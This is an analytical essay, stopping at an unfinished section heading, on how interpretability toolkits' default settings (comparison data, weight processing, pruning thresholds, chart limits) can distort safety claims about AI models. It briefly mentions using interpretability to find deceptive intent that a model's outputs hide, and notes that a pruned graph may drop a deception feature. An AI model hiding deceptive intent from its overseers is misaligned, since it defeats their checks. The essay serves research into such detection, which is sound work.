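# How the Default Settings of Interpretability Tools Shape Safety Claims about AI Models

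## What a default is and how it could reach a safety claim

Interpretability is the study of what a machine-learning model has learned and why it behaves as it does, not only of its outputs. Researchers often rely on a toolkit, a software package or website that supplies ready-made methods and displays. The toolkit's developers choose in advance which method runs first, which data serve as a point of comparison, which cut-off a result must reach to be shown, and which chart appears first. A default is any such choice that takes effect because the user made none.

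A tool's results can end up in a safety claim. This is a statement about how risky a model is, or why it behaves as it does, offered as a reason to trust, fix, release or withhold the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), lists two such uses of results: finding deceptive intent that a model's outputs hide, and verifying that a model lacks some capability. A default that affected the results may also have affected the claim based on them.

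*Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, a page in the documentation of the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives a small example. The developers train a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many decision trees, on data that include a column of random numbers. The forest correctly classifies every training example and 81.4% of the examples it has not seen. The trained forest comes with an importance score, which adds up how much each input helps the trees sort the training examples into uniform groups. This score ranks the random column among the most important inputs. The column has many distinct values and so offers many places to split the data. A tree with no limit on its growth can therefore nearly always find a split in it that separates a few leftover training examples, and every such split adds to the column's score.

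The developers named the column "random_num", so nobody is fooled. Suppose an analyst at a bank does the same with a loan model whose data include an application number. The analyst runs the tool with its default settings, reads the bar chart and writes, "The model relies heavily on the application number." A manager holds the model back. The analyst's sentence is partly true, since the trees do split on the number, but the analyst has mistaken memorised noise for something the model needs to predict well. A score that measures how much accuracy on unseen data falls when each column is shuffled in turn would have come closer to what the manager wanted to know.

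### Four steps from default to decision

The default in the bank's software can affect the manager's decision through four steps. The default affects the output, here a chart with the application number near the top. The analyst forms a belief from the chart, then writes some of that belief down as a claim, and the manager acts on the claim. The default's influence can end at any step. Another score might give the same ranking, the analyst might distrust the chart, a colleague might add a caveat, or the manager might have held the model back anyway.

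Anyone with the code can test how a default affects the output by changing the setting and rerunning the analysis. Learning how users interpret that output requires studying the users. Taschdjian (2020), in *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?*, interviewed data scientists at the machine-learning company H2O.ai and gives the example of a user who asks why a model refused someone a loan, sees a high number next to "missed payments", and concludes that the missed payments caused the refusal. The data scientists objected that this conclusion needs more analysis, because another variable could be responsible, or the pattern could vanish or reverse when examined more closely. *Sensible AI* (2022) cites earlier work on practitioners who misuse interpretability outputs or rely on them too much. Researchers are also susceptible to misjudging outputs, and Barez and colleagues complain that the field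 often validates its methods by whether the results look plausible.

More information can be lost when the belief is written up as a claim. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) assesses ten published papers by finding the choices in each analysis that most affect its main result, then checking how the text discusses them. Many of these choices got little or no discussion, including the statistical estimator, a rule for cleaning the sample and the selection of a subsample. The ten papers estimate treatment effects rather than explain AI models, but readers in either field would have the same problem, because they can't discount a claim to account for a choice that the text omits.

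Taschdjian retells a hospital case, published by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, in which people chose a model based on what they could say about the reasons for its behaviour. A model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care and treated them aggressively. Giving these patients less care because of that pattern would have been dangerous. In Taschdjian's account, a less accurate rule-based model was chosen over the more accurate neural network because physicians could understand the rules.

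### What the tools measure

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every layer adds its results to a shared running total, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ.

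Here h_0 encodes the input words, Attn_k is the contribution of layer k's attention heads, which mostly move information between words, and MLP_k is the contribution of a block that transforms the information at each word. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the model computes a high score for "Paris" from the stream at the last word, which is a long list of numbers. Because the stream is the sum of these contributions, a researcher can remove one and see what changes.

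Computing SHAP values requires no access to a model's activations. A SHAP value is the share of one prediction that the method attributes to one input, measured against a chosen set of comparison data. It is defined by revealing the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, with the comparison data standing in for the inputs still hidden. The SHAP value of an input is the average change in the prediction when that input is revealed. For a model that is a weighted sum of its inputs, this is the input's weight times the difference between its value and its average in the comparison data.

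Suppose a risk score rises by 0.05 for each missed payment, and an applicant has missed three. If the comparison data contain all past applicants, who missed one payment on average, the SHAP value is 0.05 × (3 − 1) = +0.10. If the data contain only rejected applicants, who missed four on average, it is 0.05 × (3 − 4) = −0.05. The model and the applicant haven't changed, but the missed payments now count in the applicant's favour. Both figures are correct, and readers can't tell which comparison was used if a chart omits it. Neither figure describes the computation between input and output, a limit that Barez and colleagues note for this whole family of methods.

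In ablation, the researcher replaces some of the model's internal activations and observes how the output changes. The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from a run on another input, which researchers usually call patching. Suppose an attention head contributes 6 to the score of the right answer on one prompt, 5 on an average prompt and 2 on a contrasting prompt. Replacing its output with zero lowers the score by 6, which is the head's whole contribution. Using the average lowers the score by 1, which is what the head contributes beyond its usual amount. Using the value from the contrasting prompt lowers it by 4, which is what the head contributes to the difference in score between the two prompts. The same head can therefore look essential or almost unimportant, depending on the replacement.

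Researchers use ablation to look for a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that they claim carries out one behaviour. A common test case is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a good model completes with "Mary". Researchers search for a small set of attention heads that still produces "Mary" when the rest of the model is ablated. They judge the circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole model's behaviour on the task. If the whole model favours "Mary" over "John" by 4 points and the circuit does so by 3, faithfulness is 75%. An analyst who instead counts how often "Mary" scores higher than "John" might report 100% for the same circuit. The figure also depends on the values used to replace everything outside the circuit.

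Attention heads and neurons are awkward units, though, because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, on which a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions by letting the concepts share them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the sharing. Its developers train it to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few active units out of many:

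h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ is a direction in the space of activations and each α is the strength of that direction on the input at hand. Researchers treat such a direction or unit as a feature, meaning that it stands for one concept. (Data scientists also use "feature" for an input column, which is a different thing.) How many units there are, and how few may be active at once, are decisions for whoever trains the autoencoder.

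Units come without names, so researchers usually label them by collecting the texts that activate a unit most and asking a language model for a short description. If the top texts all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the label might be "bridges", "San Francisco" or "famous landmarks". Choosing between these requires texts that activate the unit more weakly, which the labelling model may never have received. Barez and colleagues' stricter definition requires a feature's activation to both predict the concept and causally affect the model's behaviour. A label written from top texts addresses only the first requirement, and the survey warns that many features extracted by sparse autoencoders may be non-causal or illusory.

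### Settings, displays and methods

Defaults come in three kinds, and each calls for different evidence. The first kind is numerical settings, such as the size of the comparison data, the cut-off for including a connection in a circuit, or the number of active units. A user who knows about a setting can change it with a line of code, and a researcher can do the same to test whether it matters.

Other defaults determine what appears first on the screen. A web page about a feature might show the label and the strongest examples first, with the weaker ones further down. Reversing the order would not change the computation, so rerunning it could not detect an effect. Any effect would be on what readers believe after seeing the page.

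The remaining kind of default is the choice of methods or units that a tool offers. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: decompose it into parts, describe what the parts do, and validate the descriptions. A toolkit that displays neurons has already decomposed the network into neurons. Sharkey and colleagues argue that architectural parts are poor units of analysis, because neurons and attention heads respond to several things at once and whole layers are too coarse. An analyst might carefully test whether a neuron detects lies without ever asking whether a neuron is the right unit to test.

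Similarly, Taschdjian points out that a tool with only static charts rules out "what if" explanations in practice, because those require running the model again on altered inputs. Taschdjian assumes that the choice of tool constrains the explanations people select. The data scientists interviewed for the study agreed, but they were Taschdjian's colleagues, and a proper test was outside the study's scope. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), an analysis of AI ethics toolkits, makes a related argument. It borrows the term "professional vision" for the shared way people in a trade learn to see their material, and argues that toolkits help to form it. The paper examines the work that toolkits set out for their users, so it makes such an effect plausible but does not measure it.

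Whether something is a setting or a fixed method depends on the software. The type of ablation, for example, is a setting only in packages that let the user choose it.

### Why people keep defaults

Most of what researchers know about defaults comes from studies of consumer and policy decisions. *Smart Defaults* (Smith, Goldstein and Johnson, 2009) describes how New Jersey and Pennsylvania gave drivers a choice between a cheaper car insurance policy and a more expensive one that included the right to sue. In New Jersey, where the cheaper policy was the default, 21% of drivers bought the right to sue, compared with 70% in Pennsylvania, where the more expensive policy was the default.

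People keep defaults partly because doing so takes no work, but effort cannot be the only reason. Smith and colleagues report an online experiment on organ donation in which keeping and changing the default took the same number of mouse clicks, yet 82% agreed to donate when donation was the default and 42% when it was not. People may also read a default as a recommendation from whoever set it, or feel that they already own the default option and would lose something by giving it up. Sometimes they do not know they have a choice. Smith and colleagues note that many people never change their software settings, and that many may not know there are alternatives to their web browser.

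In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2017) asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document with instructions for future medical care. They told them about the default either beforehand or afterwards, with a chance to revise. The effect of the default persisted, which suggests that ignorance was not its main cause. A line in a toolkit's documentation may therefore not be enough to counter a default's effect, although preferences about medical care differ greatly from the choice of an ablation method.

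Defaults have a large average effect on people's choices, but the effect varies widely between studies. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants and found a difference of 0.68 standard deviations between opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no decisions. Ten datasets showed no significant effect, and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Defaults had larger effects where raters judged that the design conveyed a recommendation or a status quo. The ease of staying with the default made no detectable difference, but Jachimowicz and colleagues caution that the studies hardly varied it. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects than the early studies did.

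The 27 points also measure the gap between two opposite defaults, not between a default and none. In the organ-donation experiment, another group had to choose with no default, and 79% of them agreed to donate. That was close to the share under the default in favour of donation, so almost the whole effect came from the default against it. Similarly, one default setting in a toolkit might match what careful users would pick anyway, while the opposite setting misleads them.

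None of these studies involved trained analysts choosing a method. Expertise might weaken the effect, but the implied recommendation could be unusually strong when the person who set the default also wrote the software and perhaps invented the method.

### Other reasons why claims might match tools

Even if most published safety claims relied on the leading toolkit's default settings, that would not prove that the defaults had shaped the claims. The default may be the best choice, and users who weighed every option might also choose it. Publication pressure could also influence both the default and researchers' choice of method. Reviewers come to expect a certain method, researchers use it to get published, and developers make it the default because researchers want it.

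Teaching can have the same effect as publication pressure. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) asked students to explain a medical AI system's individual diagnoses. Of the students, 63% used the library method Anchors and 19% used another, LIME. These were the two methods their course had mostly taught, and the researchers acknowledge the possible bias.

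Users may instead pick the tool or setting that suits a claim they already hold. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) describes how this happens in biomedical research. Analysts face many choices, theory and guidance rarely identify a best one, and selective reporting of the most favourable results then produces false positives and inflated effects. The lack of guidance is also a problem for the "best choice" explanation, because it leaves no agreed standard for judging whether a default is the best option.

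These accounts lead to different predictions. If a default is the best choice, claims that rest on it should be more accurate than claims from other settings when researchers test both on models whose mechanisms they already know, for instance because they planted one. If publication pressure is responsible, published claims should change little when a new release changes the default, at least until reviewers change their expectations. If users choose settings to get the results they want, they should keep the default only when it supports their claim.

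Published papers alone are ambiguous evidence of whether an author noticed an analytical choice. Five of the ten papers in *When AI Analysts Disagree* contain an explicit statement about such a choice that the data do not support. One of these statements is that grouping observations differently, which affects the estimate of uncertainty, leaves the results unchanged, when in fact every headline result loses statistical significance. Whoever wrote that knew about the choice, so an unnoticed default cannot explain the error. A paper that doesn't mention a choice is harder to interpret, because its author may never have seen the choice or may have preferred not to bring it up.

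Random assignment would best separate the effect of a default from other explanations. Researchers would give practitioners the same model, the same question and copies of one toolkit that differ in a single default. A further group would have to choose the setting before running the tool. Skill, career pressure and prior belief would be equal across the groups on average, so a difference in what the groups write would have to come from the default. If the researchers recorded the output, the practitioner's belief, the written claim and the recommended decision separately, they could also see where the default's influence weakens. If they planted a known mechanism in the model, they could tell which group was wrong. To detect practitioners who try settings until they get the result they expect, the researchers could also tell a random half of each group what colleagues suspect about the model.

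Such an experiment looks feasible. Nahar and colleagues had 194 participants, who each spent about eight hours on the task. They did not assign anyone a tool, but in the first of their two experiments they randomly assigned people to one of six versions of a written policy.

Testing the effect of defaults on AI agents would be cheaper than testing it on human teams. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) had large numbers of agents test the same hypothesis on the same data, for each of three datasets, while varying only the underlying language model and the persona in the prompt. Independent runs often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. Because the researchers set the model and persona themselves, they could isolate the effect of each, which isn't possible in studies where human teams pick their own methods. Varying a toolkit's default instead of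 the persona would be a small change to the design. The results would not automatically apply to people, since an agent may have no sense of effort and no reputation to protect. They would still matter because researchers have begun to give agents parts of interpretability work.

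## What the main toolkits choose for their users

SHAP is a free Python package for computing SHAP values, and a user can get a chart from it with three lines of code. The example in SHAP's *bar plot*, a page of the package's documentation, passes a trained model and a table of data to an "explainer", computes the values and plots them. The code doesn't specify which algorithm to run, how many rows of comparison data to use, which units to report, how to combine thousands of predictions into one chart or how many inputs to show, so the package uses defaults its developers chose. For the algorithm, the default is an "auto" setting in the main SHAP interface, which picks one of seven.

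Code and documentation show what users get if they keep the defaults, but not how many do. The latest full release in SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) is version 0.52.0, from 28 May 2026. The developers' list of changes for the next version, 0.53, includes no changes to the defaults described here.

### Comparison data in SHAP and InterpretML

As with the missed payments, the comparison data can determine whether a SHAP value is positive or negative. For a model with a single input, f(x) = 3x, the input's SHAP value at x = 4 is 12 − 6 = +6 if the comparison value is 2, and 12 − 15 = −3 if it is 5.

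SHAP's tree explainer, which handles models built from decision trees, doesn't require users to choose a comparison. Since version 0.47 (March 2025), it has used an "interventional" method if the user supplies comparison data. If the user supplies none, it uses the number of training examples that went down each branch of the trees. Leaving out one argument therefore changes the method as well as the comparison. It also makes it easy to claim that an applicant looks risky compared with the people in the training data. A rejected applicant may want to know what set them apart from people who were approved, but to show that, the analyst has to select approved applicants and supply their data.

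InterpretML, a Microsoft package that offers SHAP among its methods, has no such fallback. In version 0.7.0, its SHAP explainer for trees requires users to supply comparison data, according to a copy of the documentation on the software site Tessl. Users may supply the whole training set.

The interventional method varies inputs without regard to how they occur together, as *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains. To calculate the credit for age, it may run the model on a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The result is a fair account of how the model's formula uses age, but it is weaker evidence of how the model treats real applicants, because some of the inputs being averaged describe people who cannot exist.

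Another default in SHAP's standard class for hiding inputs in a table limits the comparison data to 100 rows, sampled from the full data if there are more. Suppose x averages 3.8 in the full data, with a standard deviation of 5. For x = 4, the SHAP value in the model above is 3 × (4 − 3.8) = +0.6. The average of 100 random rows typically misses the full average by 5/√100 = 0.5, which moves the SHAP value by 1.5, so the sign could come out either way. For x = 10, the SHAP value is 18.6, and an error of 1.5 hardly matters. A hundred rows are therefore enough to identify what drove an extreme case, but not to tell which way an input near its average pushed the output. Before version 0.52.0, the package gave no message when it took this sample. It now logs one at the "INFO" level, which Python does not normally display.

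The units also depend on the model. For a yes-or-no model from the library XGBoost, the tree explainer reports log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". A SHAP value of +1 moves one applicant from 50% to 73% and another from 95% to only 98%. For a random forest from scikit-learn, the same call reports probabilities. Log-odds are good enough for claims about which input had the most effect on a prediction, but a reader can't tell from the SHAP value alone how many percentage points an input added. Users can ask for probabilities instead, but only with the interventional method, so anyone who relied on the fallback has to find comparison data first.

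### The standard bar chart

SHAP's bar chart summarises a whole model by averaging the absolute SHAP values for each input over all cases and ranking the inputs by the result. It shows at most ten bars unless the user asks for more. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) reports that InterpretML ranks inputs in the same way.

Dropping the sign stops positive and negative values from cancelling out, but inputs with very different effects can then have bars of the same length. The average size is 5 for an input that scores +5 in every case, for one that scores +5 in half the cases and −5 in the rest, and for one that scores +50 in a tenth of the cases and 0 otherwise. In a medical model, the first raises every patient's predicted risk, the second raises it for half the patients and lowers it for the other half, and the third raises it a great deal for a small minority.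 The chart supports only the claim that the three inputs move predictions by the same amount on average.

The ten-bar limit makes rare effects even harder to see. An input that adds 5 for one patient in a hundred has an average size of 0.05 and will not get its own bar if ten other inputs have larger averages. An analyst who glances at the chart can easily write "the model relies mainly on age and blood pressure." A hospital deciding whether to use the model might instead need to know that no group of patients gets its predictions from something improper, and the chart provides almost no evidence for that.

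Okeson and colleagues trained one model on US census data and another on health-survey data, then ranked the inputs by other statistics alongside the usual one. The usual ranking missed behaviour that was present only for a subset of people. One of their alternatives is the range, the gap between an input's highest and lowest SHAP values, which highlights inputs that strongly affect the model's predictions for a few people. SHAP's documentation shows how to draw separate bars for men and women with a small change to the plotting line, but the analyst has to choose this option and suspect the right group.

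### Copying a language model or wrapping it

Researchers who study a language model's activations need software that can read and replace them. Most of the models they study are available through Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face. A toolkit's developers can either rewrite each model themselves or wrap Hugging Face's version in code that gives access to its activations.

TransformerLens, which *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a newer toolkit, describes as widely used, took the first route for years. The TransformerLens developers rewrote every model to one plan, with the same names for the same parts, so a researcher could run one analysis on several models and compare them. However, this meant the researcher studied a copy. Inferring that an attention head behaves the same way in the released model depends on the copy being exact, and any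 divergence was a possible source of bugs.

NNsight runs Hugging Face's own code, so its results apply directly to the released model, but comparing models takes more work because Hugging Face gives the same parts different names in different models. For example, GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h` and Llama's are at `model.model.layers`.

On 17 April 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new loader, TransformerBridge, that wraps the original Hugging Face model. It covers 48 architectures, whereas version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen model families. The old loader still works, but Larson, the project's main maintainer, recommends the new one for new work. Unlike the old loader, the new one doesn't alter the model's weights on loading by default, a difference that affects many analyses.

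Some arithmetic shows why anyone would alter them. A language model gives each possible next word a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Adding the same constant c to every word's score, or logit, multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(c), so the probabilities stay the same. A component can therefore add a lot to the score for "Paris" without making "Paris" any likelier. Suppose a model knows only three words and, with unaltered weights, an attention head adds 12 to the score for "Paris" and 9 each to "Lyon" and "Rome". The old loader subtracts the average over all words, here 10, which leaves +2 for "Paris" and −1 for each of the others. The subtraction is meant to make researchers "less misled by components that just add something to every logit", according to TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer*.

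This problem doesn't affect an analyst who compares two words, since the gap between "Paris" and "Lyon" is 3 either way. But the old loader's other main alteration can change the result of such comparisons. Just before scoring, the model rescales the residual stream with learned weights, and the old loader multiplies these into the scoring weights. This leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but an analyst who applies the original scoring weights to a head's output leaves out the rescaling and may get the wrong gap.

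TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that unaltered weights produce "different (wrong) attributions" in methods that translate activations into word scores. By that account, the new loader's default gives wrong answers in a common analysis unless users add one line to restore the old behaviour. The new default does make the model's scores match Hugging Face's, so it suits the claim "these are the scores the released model computes" better than the claim "this head pushes the model towards Paris", which the old default suited.

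Someone updating an old notebook might change only the line that loads the model. TransformerLens' documentation is inconsistent about whether the old names for activations would still work. According to the migration guide, they work with the new loader, so the notebook would run and print different numbers, which the user might not notice. According to the page on compatibility mode, they work only after the extra line, so the notebook would stop with an error.

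TransformerLens' *Special Cases* recommends leaving the weights of mixture-of-experts models unaltered. These models send each word through a few of their many sub-networks, and a tiny numerical difference can send a word to a different sub-network. A researcher who wants to know which heads make the model more likely to predict a word then has to do the centring and rescaling by hand.

### The start-of-text token

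A tokenizer cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By default, TransformerLens adds a token at the front to mark the start of the text, even for models trained without one. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* explains that attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting state. Without the extra token, they might attend to the first real word instead, and an analyst might think that the word mattered.

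The extra token also shifts every other token by one position. In "The capital of France is", counting from zero with one token per word, "France" is at position 3. Adding the start-of-text token moves "France" to position 4 and "of" to position 3. An analyst who replaces the activations at position 3, thinking it is "France", and sees little effect might conclude that the model ignores the country. The developers trace most errors of this kind to this setting.

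When the model generates text, however, TransformerBridge ignores the setting and uses the tokenizer's normal behaviour, because overriding that behaviour can degrade the text without warning. An analyst who studies the activations on a prompt and then generates an answer may therefore have given the model two slightly different inputs, and a claim about why the model gave the answer has to account for that difference.

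### The Transformers 4.54 update

A toolkit that wraps Hugging Face's code also depends on it. Before version 4.54 of Transformers, a layer in a Llama or Qwen model returned a tuple (a fixed sequence of items) with the activations first. Since 4.54, it has returned only the activations. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, where the code kept running but no longer did what the researchers intended.

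For example, old code takes item 0 of a layer's output, which used to hold the activations for every prompt in a batch. The output is now the activations themselves, arranged by prompt, so item 0 holds only those for the first prompt. Suppose a researcher runs eight prompts together and ablates a layer by setting item 0 to zero. Before the update, this removed the layer's output for all eight prompts. Now it removes the output for only one, so the average effect shrinks to about an eighth and the researcher may report that the layer hardly matters.

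Dumas wrote nnterp, a thin layer on top of NNsight, to combine the exactness of a wrapped model with consistent names. In any supported model, `model.layers_output[5]` gives the layer's activations, whether or not the layer returns a tuple. When a user loads a model, nnterp automatically checks that outputs have the expected shape, that each head's attention weights sum to 1, that changing an activation changes the model's output, and that skipping layers doesn't break the order of cause and effect. These tests caught the 4.54 change on the first day.

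The incident is good evidence that a hidden change can alter results, but Dumas does not list the affected experiments, so it does not establish that a false claim was published. Dumas calls the four tests sanity checks rather than guarantees, and none of them would detect that an analyst had studied the token "of" instead of "France".

nnterp has defaults of its own. It turns off access to attention weights unless the user requests it, because that access requires a slower way of running the model. Its ready-made methods include the logit lens, which turns a layer's activations into word predictions, and steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations. The numbers inside an MLP block were still on the list of future work in 2025. With these tools a researcher can quickly claim that the model has settled on "Paris" by layer 20, while a claim about a single neuron takes more work.

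Murano, the toolkit that Bayat Makou and colleagues built on nnterp, has a default that affects claims about circuits. Its path-patching tool tests whether one component affects another by changing the first and recording what reaches the second. By default, the effect can travel through the MLP blocks in between, though an optional setting freezes them. A positive result under this default therefore means that the first component influences the second, but not necessarily through a direct connection. Bayat Makou and colleagues used this default when they repeated a well-known study of the "Mary and John" task, and they caution that MLP blocks may carry part of the effects they found.

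### What a circuit-tracing graph leaves out

Finding a circuit by hand is slow, and the tools are scattered over several libraries. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a package that finds, draws and tests circuits in one place. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to one output and how strongly each affected the next. The features come from transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and approximate an MLP block using many units, only a few of which are active at a time.

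A single prompt activates too many features for anyone to read the full graph, so the software prunes it. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the package's page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), lists the defaults. The software considers at most 7,500 features, then keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence. It prunes connections in the same way, with a threshold of 98%.

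Suppose one feature has 50% of the influence on an answer, another has 30%, and twenty more have 1% each. At the default cut-off, the graph contains only the first two features. At 90% it contains twelve. The default therefore makes it easier to claim that a model reached its answer through a few recognisable steps, and harder to claim that many weak influences together made a difference. Nor does the default graph justify claiming that a concept played no part. If it contains no feature for deception, one of the twenty features that the software removed might still have been about deception.

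By default, the software traces only the most likely next words, stopping once they cover 95% of the probability or once it has traced ten. If a model gives "No" a probability of 96% and "Yes" 1%, the graph covers only "No". Safety evaluators may care more about the "Yes", particularly if thousands of people will ask the model the same question.

The standard graph takes each attention head's pattern, meaning which words it draws information from, as given, so no choice of threshold can make the graph explain that pattern. In the "Mary and John" task, the graph can show information about "Mary" reaching the last word. But it doesn't explain why the heads drew on "Mary" rather than "John", which is the interesting step. An analyst could claim to have traced the answer to "Mary" and still not know how the model chose that name.

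Researchers have since developed ways to include attention in attribution graphs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of features and adds the result to the graphs. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, built graphs with separate nodes for attention. The website Neuronpedia can now generate these for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, according to its *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. Users of that model can choose whether to include attention, but the tools may still not offer that choice for other models.

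Neuronpedia, which publicly displays many of these graphs, also has display defaults. When its developers described the graph page, the public menus featured graphs for Gemma-2-2b from the circuit-tracer package and graphs for Claude Haiku 3.5 from Anthropic's paper. The developers added other people's graphs on request. When Neuronpedia added the model Qwen3-4B, it limited prompts to 64 tokens, or about two sentences, so users could not use the site to trace anything a model does only late in a long conversation.

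Later work can inherit these choices. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a method that fetches a graph through Neuronpedia, keeps the nodes above an influence cut-off, and then tests what they respond to. Those tests can't recover features that were already missing from the graph.

### Tools that suggest the questions

Whatever its settings, a toolkit may also influence which questions its users ask. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022) describes how a financial institution used IBM's toolkit of the same name, a collection of ten methods for explaining models. The institution's data scientists wanted to answer four questions about each model: which inputs matter most overall, which ones drove a particular decision, what small change would reverse the decision, and whether similar cases get the same result. The toolkit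 had a method for each question, but Arya and colleagues learned that the toolkit and its methods had inspired some of the questions.

They count this as a benefit because the toolkit helped the team think about explanation in a structured way. It may well have been a benefit, but it also means that a good fit between questions and methods is weak evidence that the methods cover what matters. The team was less likely to list a question for which the toolkit had no method, such as whether the model would behave differently once people adapted to it. The effect could spread beyond one company, since Arya and colleagues mention a group at a major financial regulator that hoped to base future rules on some of the toolkit's techniques.

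### The case for defaults

Software has to do something when the user doesn't choose a setting, and beginners often lack the knowledge to choose well. A newcomer to TransformerLens may not know that a head can raise every word's score at once, and the old loader prevented the resulting mistake. Some defaults are checks. SHAP's tree explainer verifies that the SHAP values add up to the model's raw output, unless the user turns this off. nnterp's tests found the 4.54 problem because they run automatically.

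Defaults also make results easier to compare. If two teams load a model in the same way, a difference between their findings is more likely to come from the model or the prompts than from how the weights were loaded. But teams that share a default also share its errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that the default was right.

These choices save users effort, but it is hard to measure how much. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed 10 statements of code in Murano for an experiment that took 14 in NNsight, though they note that they did not measure how long users take or how many errors they make. The practitioners whom Okeson and colleagues interviewed worried about the time it would take to compare several rankings of the same inputs. In *open source circuit tracing*, Anthropic says it released the tools to make access easier, in the hope that more people would study what goes on inside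 language models. A researcher might never start if they had to justify every threshold before seeing a first graph.

The argument about beginners' errors is plausible, and the 4.54 incident supports it, but it rests mostly on the developers' reasoning rather than experiments with beginners.

### How many users keep the defaults

By November 2021, almost 15,000 people had starred SHAP on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI Explainability 360 had 923 stars and 26,218 downloads in September 2021. These figures measure interest in the packages but don't show which settings people use.

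In the summer of 2020, Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners with experience of interpretability tools, nine of whom had used SHAP. The researchers had not set out to study the ranking by average size, but all ten practitioners used it in their work. They used it to check whether a model seemed credible, to decide which inputs to examine further, and to explain the model to others. Several knew its weaknesses, and one called ranking inputs by importance "somewhat arbitrary". Seven of the ten also made their own charts, so they had looked beyond the standard one.

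Ten people are too few for a meaningful percentage, and the researchers recruited some of them because they had written about SHAP or InterpretML or contributed to the code. It is striking that all ten still used the standard ranking, since they probably know the alternatives better than most users do. Even this much evidence is missing for the language-model toolkits. Larson reports the number of supported models and Bayat Makou and colleagues report the lines of code, but neither source reports how many researchers keep a default setting. Larson planned an open-ended user survey after the release of TransformerLens 3.0, which could measure how many people turn compatibility mode on.

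## How defaults in statistical software affected published results

Researchers have used statistics packages for more than half a century, long enough for others to have checked some of the results. Critics say that the packages entrenched particular tests, because researchers ran whatever the menu offered, and that particular default settings produced wrong numbers. If the first claim is true, the historical record should show that researchers' habits changed when the software arrived. Checking the second requires a known right answer, or at least a second run with the setting changed.

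### The null ritual

The accusation about entrenchment mostly concerns significance tests. In these tests, a researcher starts from a null hypothesis, such as "this drug has no effect", and calculates a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the actual data if the null hypothesis is true. In *Mindless statistics*, Gigerenzer (2004) calls the routine that psychologists built on these tests the "null ritual". Whatever the problem, they always set up a null hypothesis of no difference or no correlation, without working out what their own hypothesis predicts, then reject the null hypothesis and accept their own if the p-value is below 5%.

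The ritual makes it easy to confirm a theory with almost no content. Gigerenzer cites the psychologist Niels Waller, who used personality questionnaires from more than 81,000 people. For each of 511 questions, Waller had a computer pick at random whether men or women would score higher. With so many people, even small differences were statistically significant, and 46% of the random predictions were confirmed.

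The statisticians whose work the ritual draws on would have objected to it. By the 1950s Ronald Fisher wanted researchers to report the exact p-value without a fixed cut-off, and to test null hypotheses only when they knew little about a problem. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted researchers to state two specific hypotheses and choose a cut-off based on how serious each kind of mistake would be. According to Gigerenzer, textbook authors in psychology and education merged the two theories and presented the result as statistics itself.

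The dates make it hard to blame software for the ritual of significance testing. Gigerenzer writes that psychology's courses, journals and professional associations adopted it in the mid-1950s. The statistical package BMD appeared in the first half of the 1960s, and its rival SPSS, which became the best-known package in social science, followed in 1968. *From Tools to Theories* (Gigerenzer, 1991) reports that by about 1967, some 70% of experimental articles already used analysis of variance, a common significance test.

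Statistical packages could have made it harder for researchers to break the habit of searching their output for significant results. The packages automatically mark results with one, two or three stars, which Gigerenzer thinks encourages this searching. If one star means p < 0.05, an analyst who runs 20 independent tests on pure noise has a 64% chance of getting at least one star.

### Universities, publishers and editors

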